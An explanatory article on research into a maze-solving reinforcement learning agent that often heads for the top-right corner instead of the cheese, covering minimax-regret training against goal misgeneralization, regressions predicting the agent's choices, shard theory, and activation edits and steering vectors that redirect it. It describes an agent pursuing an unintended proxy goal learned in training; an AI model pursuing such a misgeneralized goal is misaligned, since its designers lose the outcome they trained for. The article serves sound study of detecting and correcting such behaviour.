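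They tried this with ten region sizes. The method improved reward in fully random mazes for seven of them, most of all for the 4×4 region, and made no difference for the other three. It could not help the 1×1 agent, because the cheese is always in the corner in that agent's training mazes. Even a perfect judge would find nothing to correct there. GPT-4 was a fairly weak judge. It could tell whether a route reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would get about 50. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer, so the supervisor did not have to be good at solving mazes for the method to help.

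In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change how training levels are chosen. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can lead to a worse result than pursuing the intended goal, as when the cheese is away from the corner. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 per level on average. If training tends to stop within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this policy.

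Regret is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the result of the current policy:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where θ is the level, *V* is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. The corner-seeking mouse now faces level after level with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, this is enough. A policy that sees the whole level can be optimal on every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum can lose at most ε on any level, whatever mixture it meets later.

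In practice, the adversary has to find distinguishing levels and recognize them. The researchers tested this in three grid-world games, using a network similar to the maze agent's. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the cheese-in-the-corner game and a keys-and-chests game unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game. The most advanced one, which edits levels and is given the best possible score on each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

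The same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible score from the highest one the agent had achieved so far. Agents rarely score well by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered. If the original training set contains no distinguishing levels, as in the basic experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the method works only if its edits can create them and the reward on those levels is correct.

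Abdel Sadek and colleagues still describe goal misgeneralization as an open problem. Brown and Young try to predict it before deployment. Their model uses a few numbers to represent what an agent values and simulates how each stage of training would change them. It predicts the agents' choices between objects well, including for kinds of training sequence the researchers had not used to fit it, though so far only in small mazes with simple coloured shapes.

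## When does this agent choose the cheese over the corner?

The 5×5 agent gets the cheese in most mazes but not all. To find out why, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 random mazes and ran the agent once in each. They discarded mazes with no decision square, and mazes with the cheese in the training region because they wanted to test behaviour outside it. Of the remaining 5,239 runs, 71.4% ended at the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, so a useful explanation has to predict the outcome more accurately than that.

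The analysis records only whether the mouse got the cheese, so the other runs include some in which it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

Mini and colleagues tried 11 measurements of each maze. Ten were distances between pairs of places, either in a straight line or in steps along the corridors, and the last was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the board. Six of the measurements, each used alone, predict whether the mouse gets the cheese with more than 71.4% accuracy. All six are distances from the cheese to the decision square, the top-right square or the training region. The mouse is less likely to get the cheese when these distances are long. For each pair of places, the straight-line distance predicts better than the number of steps.

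### Three distances that predict the choice

The final model uses three distances in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = 1.355 − 1.405*a* − 0.577*b* − 0.516*c*

Here *a* is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, *b* is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *c* is the straight-line distance between them. The model predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes it was not fitted on.

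The coefficients can't be per maze square. If they were, cheese 10 squares from the corner would lower *z* by 14, and the mouse would almost never get it. They make sense if 0 stands for the average distance and 1 for one standard deviation above it, which is a common way to scale measurements for this kind of model. On that reading, the model gives these probabilities:

| Maze | *z* | P(cheese) |
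|---|---|---|
| All three distances average | 1.355 | 79% |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.050 | 49% |
| Path to the cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.778 | 69% |
| Straight line to the cheese one standard deviation longer | 0.839 | 70% |

Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs. But other evidence also suggests that the distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing that distance from the model lowers its accuracy to 75.9%. Their blog post shows a maze where the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and another where it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

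Path length could matter only because the mouse moves partly at random, so a longer walk gives it more chances to go astray even if its tendency to head for the cheese is unchanged. To test this, the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path while keeping every straight-line distance the same, and looked only at the first move from the decision square. The probability of moving towards the cheese reliably fell.

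### Distances that rise and fall together

A regression has trouble separating predictors that rise and fall together. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.886 between the two distances. Shifting weight from one distance to the other barely changes the regression's accuracy, so even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading. After a commenter raised this problem under the blog post, the researchers redid the analysis more carefully.

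The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. A correlation of 0.886 alone gives 1 / (1 − 0.785), or about 4.65, and the reported values for the two distances are 4.64 and 4.66. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. A factor of 4.65 makes the standard error of a coefficient a little more than twice as large as it would be with unrelated predictors. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05 in the three-variable model, so its effect is much easier to separate.

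Mini and colleagues then fitted a model with all six successful distances, on 2,000 random splits of the data:

| Distance | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cheese to training region, steps | −0.003 |
| Cheese to training region, straight line | +0.282 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | +1.142 |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.522 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | −1.200 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | −0.523 |

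The paper prints the last coefficient as +0.523, which must be a misprint for −0.523, the value in the original analysis. According to the text, this distance is one of only three whose coefficients never changed sign, and its effect is negative when it is the only predictor.

The final model uses only the three distances with stable signs. As another check, the researchers fitted models on 200 random subsets of the variables. According to the paper, none of the three changed sign in these models either, but in a comment under the blog post, the researchers mention a few sign changes for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

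The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese may affect the agent's choice, but the evidence is weak, and this effect is the least certain of the three. Removing this distance from the regression model lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%. Removing the number of steps instead lowers it to 81.9%, so a model with either distance predicts almost as well as a model with both. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference. Hand edits that changed it gave mixed results, and in similar regressions on 13 of the n×n agents, its coefficient was zero for three and positive for one. The paper nevertheless says that its conclusions held in the second batch, and its main text describes cheese-seeking as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

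### Why the blog post has different figures

The blog post reports an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". For that result, the researchers fitted a model with four features instead of three on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000. They don't explain why the baseline later rose to 71.4%. The blog post doesn't mention excluding mazes with the cheese in the training region, but that exclusion should have lowered the baseline, because the agent always gets the cheese in those mazes.

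The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the training region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so a mouse farther from the region was more likely to choose the cheese. This surprised the researchers, who had expected cheese-seeking to be strongest in situations like those in training. On its own, the feature had the opposite sign and predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". They found that adding almost any fourth variable to the other three improved accuracy, often with a flipped sign, and that these gains did not accumulate when they combined the variables. They concluded that the feature was a statistical artifact and dropped it.

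### What a discounting agent would care about

Straight-line distance is interesting because an agent that only wants reward soon should ignore it. Suppose the mouse assigns a fixed value *C* to the cheese and *K* to the corner, and discounts both by γ per step. At the decision square, the cheese is *m* steps away and the corner *n* steps away. The mouse should choose the cheese if

γ^*m* *C* > γ^*n* *K*, or equivalently *m* − *n* < ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(1/γ).

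This condition depends only on step counts, so cheese just behind a wall but 12 steps away through the corridors has the same value as cheese 12 steps down a straight corridor.

Training used a discount factor γ of 0.999, so even the step counts should rarely matter. If the cheese were worth 10% more than the corner, the mouse would choose it even when it was 95 steps farther away. Path length could have the observed effect only if discounting were much steeper or the two goals were almost exactly equal in value.

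The condition also gives a reason to reconsider the dropped feature, because it implies that a mouse farther from the corner should be more willing to take the cheese. A commenter under the blog post interpreted the positive coefficient similarly. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is *m* + *n*. The six-variable model already includes *m*, so the coefficient of +1.142 on the length of the whole path reflects the effect of *n*, and it has the sign that discounting predicts. The sign flip doesn't rule out a real effect either. When the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese probably tends to be far from the corner too, which could hide the effect when the feature is the only predictor.

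The mouse may therefore weigh the length of both routes, as a discounting agent would. But in the same regression, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner still has the largest coefficient, though it should have no effect once both route lengths are included. This is better evidence against the idea that the mouse has two goals with fixed values than the weak effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

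### Shards or a utility function

Mini and colleagues interpret these results with shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed as an account of human values. CHAI's 2022 summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, illustrates the theory with friendship. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard, an influence on later decisions that becomes active in similar situations. The reference page *Shard Theory* also defines shards in artificial networks, as computations that steer behaviour in certain contexts. Reward makes a shard more likely to become active again when the network receives similar inputs.

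The main alternative is a utility function, which assigns a fixed value to each outcome and which the agent tries to maximise in every situation. The introduction to Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) includes the question of whether superhuman AI will resemble a coherent optimiser of this kind or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

In training, the maze agent earned its reward by moving towards cheese that was close to the top-right corner and usually close to the mouse at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Shard theory predicts that the more a new maze resembles those situations, the more strongly cheese will attract the agent. The negative coefficients on all three distances fit this prediction. Turner had proposed testing for an effect of straight-line distance before the project began, so the researchers did not invent this explanation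 after seeing the data. However, shard theory doesn't specify how to measure resemblance, so it could also have explained a result in which only path length mattered.

The researchers prefer to describe the agent with shards rather than a utility function. They suspect that its priorities change as it moves through a maze, which no utility function over cheese and corner would allow. Even if its priorities are consistent, the researchers expect that a utility function could reproduce them only by combining distances in a complicated and unnatural way.

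The researchers also describe a fairly simple utility function that might explain the agent's choices. On every turn, the agent gains more value the closer it is to the top-right corner, plus a constant amount if it is on the cheese's square. The function discounts future value and doesn't account for the episode ending when the agent reaches the cheese. Cheese near the corner is then especially valuable because the agent can collect both kinds of value there, and discounting favors cheese that takes fewer steps to reach. This accounts for the two effects the researchers are confident about. It doesn't explain an effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, but that effect disappeared in the second batch.

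The researchers doubt that such a function would predict the agent's behaviour well in detail, but they say it deserves a fair test. Data from decision squares can't provide that test, because they include only one choice per maze, and inconsistency would appear only across several positions in the same maze. An arrow plot covers all of those positions, so it would be the natural way to check.

Brown and Young's results don't rule out an effect of distance on their agents' choices. One score per object predicted most of those choices, as we would expect if the agents had utility functions. But they summarised each pair of objects by how often the agent reached each one first over 100 episodes, which averages out distance. An agent could have stable preferences between objects on average and still prefer whichever is closer in a particular maze.

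Even if the agent has shards, that wouldn't show how each one works. *ricraz's shortform* criticises the original proposal for treating most shards as optimisers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. On ricraz's view, the idea of shards is useful because it allows for a gradual spectrum from heuristics to agents, and simple heuristics may combine into something that pursues goals by their consequences. A cheese shard could therefore be a narrow rule or contain a small search, and either would be compatible with the statistics on when the mouse goes for the cheese.

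### Does the cheese matter only nearby?

Later experiments on the same network tested whether the cheese's influence is local. The experimenter removed all the inner walls from a 15×15 maze and drew arrow plots with and without cheese. In the empty maze, the mouse headed clearly for the top right only when near an edge or another corner, and in the middle it had no obvious preferred direction. Adding cheese changed the arrows around it but barely changed distant ones, wherever the cheese was.

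Linear probes, simple models trained to read a given fact off a network's activations, detected whether the maze contained cheese with perfect accuracy at most layers, and with about 90% accuracy even at the output that gives the action probabilities. The experimenter had expected the later layers to carry no information about cheese that was too far away to affect the mouse. Distance still mattered in those layers, where adding cheese changed the activations most when the mouse was right beside it, and much less when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

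So the network registers distant cheese but seems to give it little weight. This fits the idea of a shard that becomes stronger in certain contexts, but it also fits a single rule that weights cheese by distance. The experiments can't separate the effects of path length and straight-line distance, because the two are nearly the same in a maze without walls. Such mazes are also very different from anything in training, and a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

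### Would a better learner always find the cheese?

All these findings come from one trained network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that retraining with a different random seed can change what an agent prefers, although one member of the maze team reported that retrained networks with the same architecture behaved similarly. More fundamentally, a better learner might not behave like this at all.

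In an online discussion of the statistics, a commenter predicted that as agents become more capable, "it finds the cheese" will describe them more simply and accurately than shards do. The commenter proposed testing this with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to model the environment, another to estimate future reward and a third to choose actions. They offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, trained in the same mazes, would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. The team member gave no numerical odds but would be "somewhat surprised" by a result above 90% and "very surprised" by one above 99%.

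The team member also argued that the original network is capable enough for the task. It gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese. However, the team member thought this type of network is poorly suited to search, and that learning an explicit pathfinding algorithm would require a considerably different architecture.

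Nobody appears to have published a test with DreamerV3, so the disagreement is unresolved. A high score would count against the claim that agents trained this way keep a separate attraction to the corner. It wouldn't show that the agent searches, because DreamerV3 doesn't run a tree search when it acts. Its action network responds to the current state of the learned model and could reach the cheese every time with something like dead-end filling.

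The commenter suggested training the agent with the same number of possible cheese squares, 25, but scattered across the maze. The team member agreed that this might well produce an agent that seeks cheese everywhere.

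## How can changing one activation redirect the agent?

To redirect the mouse, Ulisse Mini and colleagues first had to find the activations that carry the cheese's location. Mini built a maze editor, and Alex Turner built a viewer that redrew the network's channels whenever someone changed the maze. Peli Grietzer used the viewer to look through a layer about halfway through the network, concentrating on the channels that differed most visibly between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. In channel 55, the activations were positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved left when the cheese did.

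A channel's activations can track the cheese's location without affecting the mouse, so Grietzer tested channel 55 by setting all its activations to zero and comparing the arrow plots for dozens of mazes. The mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he saw no other change in its behaviour.

The effect is probably small partly because other channels carry the same information. Grietzer and Turner looked through all 128 channels in the layer and found eleven that visibly follow the cheese (the "cheese-tracking channels"): 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They chose these by eye, so they could have missed a channel that tracks the cheese's location less obviously.

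The effect of raising an activation varies among the eleven channels. Channel 88 affects the mouse much as channel 55 does, but channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also applied integrated gradients, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, and found that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. A member of the team suggested that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

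### The edit, step by step

Turner had a hunch that if he moved the positive numbers in channel 55, the mouse would follow. The resulting edit is simple:

1. Choose a target square on the 25×25 board.
2. Find the matching position on the 16×16 activation grid.
3. Run the network on the current image as far as the edited layer.
4. Set the activation at that position in channel 55 to +5.5, and leave the other 32,767 activations alone.
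5. Finish the computation and draw a move from the resulting probabilities.
6. After the move, repeat steps 3 to 5 on the new image.

Fixing an activation in this way is called clamping. Because the network has no memory, the edit has to be repeated at every move.

The conversion in step 2 is linear. The grid has 16 positions for 25 squares, or 0.64 positions per square. If we number the columns of the board from 0 on the left, the centre of column *c* is at *c* + 0.5, and the matching grid column is the whole-number part of

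0.64 × (*c* + 0.5).

Rows work the same way, counted from the top. For the square in column 18 and row 6, the results are 0.64 × 18.5 = 11.84 and 0.64 × 6.5 = 4.16, so the activation to clamp is in column 11 and row 4 of the grid.

Column 17 of the board also maps to grid column 11, and row 7 also maps to grid row 4, so four neighbouring squares share this activation. At least one of them must be a wall, since four open squares in a block would form a loop. The edit therefore marks a short piece of corridor and can't single out one square within it. In smaller mazes, row and column numbers still start at the edge of the board. The playable part of a 13×13 maze begins six squares in, so its leftmost column is column 6.

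The value +5.5 is much larger than anything the cheese produces in channel 55, where its activations are normally around 0.6. Mini and colleagues picked this value by hand after trying a range of values on a single maze. A convolution is a weighted sum, so an activation nine times as large contributes about nine times as much. This probably helps the edit redirect the agent even though the real cheese is still in the image and still produces positive values in all eleven channels.

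The rest of channel 55 appears to matter little. When the researchers set the whole channel to −0.2, a typical negative value, except for a high value at the target, the mouse behaved almost as it did after the single edit. It was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive activations that the cheese had produced. The negative values have little influence partly because the next residual block starts with a ReLU, which sets them to zero. They can reach later layers only through the path that skips the block's convolutions.

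The researchers also edited all eleven channels at once, setting the matching activation in each to +1.0. In a third version, they edited seven channels that they considered effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), using a value of +2.3. Editing all eleven avoids a conflict created by the single edit, after which channel 55 has its highest value at the target while the other ten still mark the cheese. The mouse often walks competently to the target after an edit to channel 55 alone, although this conflict could have damaged its navigation. For example, if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, contradictory locations might have left the mouse lost.

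Researchers have since tried broader edits and learned ones. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes redirecting an agent with several targets by adding the same number to every activation in a channel. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses the edits to a fixed network that controls a team of simulated robots. This policy can change the edits as the situation changes, whereas the maze edit uses the same value at every step.

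### Do the channels carry only the cheese's location?

Because +5.5 is far outside the normal range, the mouse's reaction to it may not show how the network ordinarily uses channel 55. Resampling avoids this problem by using only values that the network computes itself. The researchers run the network on a second maze, record the values in the eleven cheese-tracking channels, and use them to replace the values in those channels while the network processes the first maze. The other 117 channels keep their values from the first maze.

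Mini and colleagues tested whether these eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by carrying information about where the cheese is. If so, replacing their activations with ones from a maze with different walls should not change the mouse's behavior, as long as the cheese is in the same place. Using activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other location.

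Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is strong evidence that the channels influence the mouse largely through the cheese's location.

Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, the first figure would be well below 100%, because the new location may lie along the same branch as the old one, leaving the best move unchanged, or may be somewhere the mouse would ignore real cheese. In the researchers' examples, when the activations came from a maze with the cheese near the training region, the mouse went to that cheese's location. When they came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right, which is the second kind of failure.

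The 11% is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts no change at all. In some of these cases, two moves may have had almost the same probability, so a tiny disturbance reversed their order. But that disturbance must still come from something other than the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak effect through other features of the maze. This is plausible because each activation in this layer can depend on a patch of the image up to 45 pixels wide, which contains many walls.

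A second test covered every open square in 30 mazes. For each square, the researchers measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the probability of going up falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance is 0.1, or 10%. As a control, they resampled eleven channels chosen at random from the remaining 117.

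| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed the probabilities about 43% more on average when the cheese in the second maze could be anywhere than when it was in the same place. The cheese's location made little difference for the random channels. Turner still found these results somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. With the cheese in the same place, resampling the cheese-tracking channels should have had almost no effect, but it changed the probabilities more than resampling random channels did.

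The researchers suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves in general, so any disturbance to them, even an irrelevant one, would have a larger effect. They compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while resampling channel 52 changed them by 0.06% in both cases. This fits their explanation, but they compared only two channels.

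The average also doesn't show where the changes happen. A 13×13 maze always has 97 open squares, made up of 49 that are open in every maze of that size and the 48 passages needed to connect them without a loop. If resampling completely reversed the mouse's choice at one fork and changed nothing else, the average change would be only 1/97, or about 1%, yet the mouse could end up on the opposite side of the maze. A 1% change on every square would give the same average but hardly affect the route. In a 25×25 maze, which has 337 open squares, completely reversing the choice at one fork would give an average change of just 0.3%.

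A commenter on the blog post proposed weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it, so that dead ends it rarely enters would count for less. The figures for decision squares partly address this problem because they cover only the place where the choice matters most. They also show a much clearer difference, 40% against 11%, so they are better evidence of what the channels do.

### How likely is the mouse to reach the target?

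Resampling shows that the channels affect the mouse's choices, but not how well someone can steer it to a particular square. To measure this, Mini and colleagues introduced the normalized path probability. If the direct path from the starting square to the target has *t* steps, and *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each step, then

*P*_path = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

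This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. For a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6. Taking the root keeps distant targets from scoring badly just because there are more probabilities to multiply. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.6 at every step scores 0.6 whether the target is three steps away or thirty.

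The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and used each open square in turn as the target. They displayed the results as heatmaps, where each square's colour shows the score when that square is the target. In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. Editing more channels worked better even when the researchers tried larger values in the single-channel edit, so larger values alone don't explain the advantage.

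The average of 0.647 is a probability per step, so the chance of completing a direct walk of several steps is much lower. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step, it completes a direct ten-step walk with probability 0.647^10, or about 1.3%. Raising the probability per step to 0.695 doubles that chance to about 2.6%, which is still low.

These percentages exclude cases where the mouse reaches the target after pauses or detours. Suppose the target is ten steps down a corridor, and on each turn the mouse moves forward with probability 0.647 and otherwise stands still. It is certain to arrive eventually and takes about 15.5 turns on average, but the probability that it walks there without pausing is only 1.3%. This probability can be low even for a mouse that usually moves correctly. Crossing a 13×13 maze to the opposite corner takes at least 24 steps, and a mouse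 that makes the correct move 90% of the time would do this without deviating in only 8% of attempts.

The measure can also overstate success, so a high average doesn't establish that the network picks the right branch at forks. On a ten-step path, nine moves might have a probability of 0.95 while the correct move at the one important fork has a probability of 0.05. The normalized path probability would be about 0.71, which is higher than the average for either edit. But the mouse would take the wrong branch nearly every time, and if that branch leads to the top-right corner, it may never come back.

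Removing the cheese makes the measurements less noisy, but it also makes the mouse easier to redirect, because the edit has to overcome only the mouse's other tendencies, such as its attraction to the top right. The averages therefore don't show how often an edit can draw the mouse away from real cheese. Mini and colleagues show individual mazes where the single edit does this, but they don't give a rate.

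These results are most useful for comparing edits in the same mazes. Measuring how often the mouse reaches the target within a fixed number of moves would show more directly how well an edit controls the mouse in practice.

### Where the edit fails

The edit redirects the mouse more reliably to targets near the top-right path, which runs from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues tested the seven-channel edit on 100 mazes and found that the normalized path probability falls from about 0.9 for targets on this path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. It then levels off near 0.2, which is also what a mouse would score by choosing among its five moves at random.

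The unedited mouse already tends to follow the top-right path, so targets near it are easier to reach even without the edit. To account for this, the researchers divided the score with the edit by the score without it. On average the ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made even remote targets more likely. But the probability of reaching a target can still be very small. If an edit raised the probability per step from 0.1 to 0.2, a direct ten-step walk would become 1,024 times more likely but would still happen only about once in ten million attempts.

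The edits also work less well in larger mazes, although the first examples suggested the opposite. For the blog post, the researchers tried the eleven-channel edit on three random mazes and posted all the results. One maze hardly responded, and the largest seemed to allow more control than the others. The later averages over 100 mazes are better evidence.

The researchers also tested the target positions from their main single-edit examples in other mazes of the same size. In some mazes, the mouse's most likely route didn't change. In others, the mouse headed for the top right, especially when the target was far from the top-right path. An edit that works in one maze can therefore fail in another, even with the same value and position.

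Moving the real cheese to a square works better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese through circuits outside the eleven channels. That is probably part of the explanation, given how they found the channels. The edits also imitate cheese crudely. Real cheese can affect several neighbouring activations in each channel by different amounts, while the edit sets one activation in each channel to the same round number. Some of the gap might therefore remain even if they had found every relevant channel.

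The mouse often ignores even real cheese when it is far from the top-right corner. So when an edit fails to draw the mouse to a target far from that corner, the network may have registered the new location and treated it just as it treats real cheese there. The failures are therefore evidence about the agent as well as the edit. They fit a narrow rule better than a general search, although a search competing with a separate attraction to the corner could fail in the same way.

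In a comment under the blog post, Turner estimated how often editing about 11 of the 32,768 activations would bring the mouse to the other two corners. He guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but stressed that he hadn't run the statistics. He thought that also subtracting the cheese vector, a steering vector that reduces the mouse's pursuit of cheese, might raise these rates. If the estimates are roughly right, distance can't be the whole explanation, because the two corners are equally far in a straight line from the mouse's starting square and from the top-right corner, and the maze-generating procedure doesn't favour either.

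### What forecasters expected

Before publishing the results, TurnTrout posted a list of questions about the network and invited readers to record their predictions. He promised to share the findings whether or not they were impressive. One question was whether the team could easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of random mazes by editing no more than a given share of the activations.

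Five people gave a full set of probabilities for the different shares:

| Forecaster | Up to 0.01% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 1% | Up to 10% | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 35% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 62% | 65% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% | no answer |

Editing one activation changes about 0.003% of the layer, which puts it in the first column, and the eleven-channel edit changes about 0.034%, which puts it in the second. Nobody gave an edit in the first column more than a 40% chance of meeting the standard, and only B and D gave one in the second more than a 50% chance.

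Forecasters B and D, the most optimistic about small edits, had answered an earlier version of the list. B's copy of the question omits the requirement that the edit work in 75% of mazes, which may explain much of the difference. Forecaster A thought that requirement was far too demanding for specific squares. A had already talked with the team but tried to set aside what they had heard.

The published results don't settle the question. Editing a single activation can send the mouse to a range of places, which is more than most of the forecasters expected from such a small change. But Mini and colleagues never reported the share of mazes in which the edit works, and "a range of maze destinations" could mean a few squares near the top right or most of the maze. The edit might pass if the phrase means a few squares, but is very unlikely to if it means most of the maze, because the edit works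 less well away from the top-right path.

The forecasters were more confident that the network would contain something like a goal variable. They were also asked whether at least some influences on the mouse's decisions would take an obviously readable form, such as a positive activation for the place the agent is "trying" to go. A gave this 65%, C gave it 50%, and D and E each gave it 90%. B gave it about 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15% if the readable activations had to be among the inputs to the final layers. Channel 55 is between these two cases. After the results came out, people disagreed about whether it holds a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is.

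TurnTrout also asked whether researchers could change what the agent pursues without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The five forecasts ranged from about 12% to 80%. B, who gave the lowest, excluded changes to where the network perceives the cheese, and the edit to channel 55 may be such a change. The successful examples somewhat support the more optimistic forecasters, since the mouse still finds its way through corridors and around corners to the new target. Mini and colleagues did not separately measure how well the edited mouse solves mazes in general.

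Turner recorded predictions for other parts of the project, but not for the most striking result, because he was so eager to try moving the positive numbers in channel 55.

Another forecaster was 80% confident that edits to fewer than 10% of the activations could send the mouse anywhere in very small mazes. For very large mazes, they were 75% confident that the team wouldn't find an edit of that size that brought the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner at least 33% of the time. To count, the mouse had to arrive within the average number of steps it needs to reach cheese in the top-right corner. The decline with maze size fits both predictions. By Turner's rough estimates, the second prediction would fail for the top-left corner and hold for the bottom-right, but those estimates don't account for the time limit.

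## Does the cheese vector change the goal or hide the cheese?

Before anyone noticed channel 55, the maze team made the mouse ignore the cheese with a broader edit to the same layer. This was the first edit they tried.

The edit subtracts a steering vector, which is the difference between the activations on two inputs. Here the inputs are two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without it, and in both the mouse is on its starting square. Let *A*(cheese, *p*) be the layer's 32,768 activations when the cheese is present and the mouse is on square *p*, and let *A*(none, *p*) be the activations for the same image without the cheese. If *s* is the starting square, the cheese vector is

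*V* = *A*(cheese, *s*) − *A*(none, *s*).

Mini and colleagues compute this vector once per maze. At every move, they replace the layer's activations with

*A*(cheese, *p*) + α*V*

and let the network finish its computation. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Tuning α more finely made no appreciable difference.

The blog post illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse walks to a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), which the later layers receive as input.

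### Subtracting, adding and transferring the vector

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of the move towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top-right corner rose substantially, while the other moves, such as turning back or standing still, stayed about as likely as before. The mouse became noticeably more likely to go for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

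To test whether any disturbance of this size might have the same effect, the researchers added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector. The mouse then behaved incoherently, with short arrows pointing in scattered directions, whereas a mouse with the cheese vector subtracted still navigated well.

Their first hypothesis was that the vector carries a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then make the mouse seek cheese more, but it changed very little. At a typical decision square, there was little room for an increase because the probability was already 0.81. But the mouse ignores the cheese in plenty of mazes, and a stronger motivation should have changed its behavior there.

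Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at one place. Subtracting it would remove the signs of cheese there. Adding it would strengthen them, which might have no effect if the network already detects the cheese well.

One way to test this is to move the vector between mazes. Procgen generates each maze from a number called a seed, which the researchers also use as the maze's name. The vector from seed 0 has no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is somewhere else. It works in seed 795, where the walls differ in layout and colour but the cheese is in the same place as in seed 0, although the mouse was only weakly attracted to the cheese there to begin with. A vector often works in another maze if the cheese is within two squares of its original position, both horizontally and vertically.

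| Test | Expected if the vector carries a general motivation | Expected if it marks cheese at one place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it | More cheese-seeking | Little change | Little change |
| Subtracting it where the cheese is elsewhere | Less cheese-seeking | No change | Usually no change |
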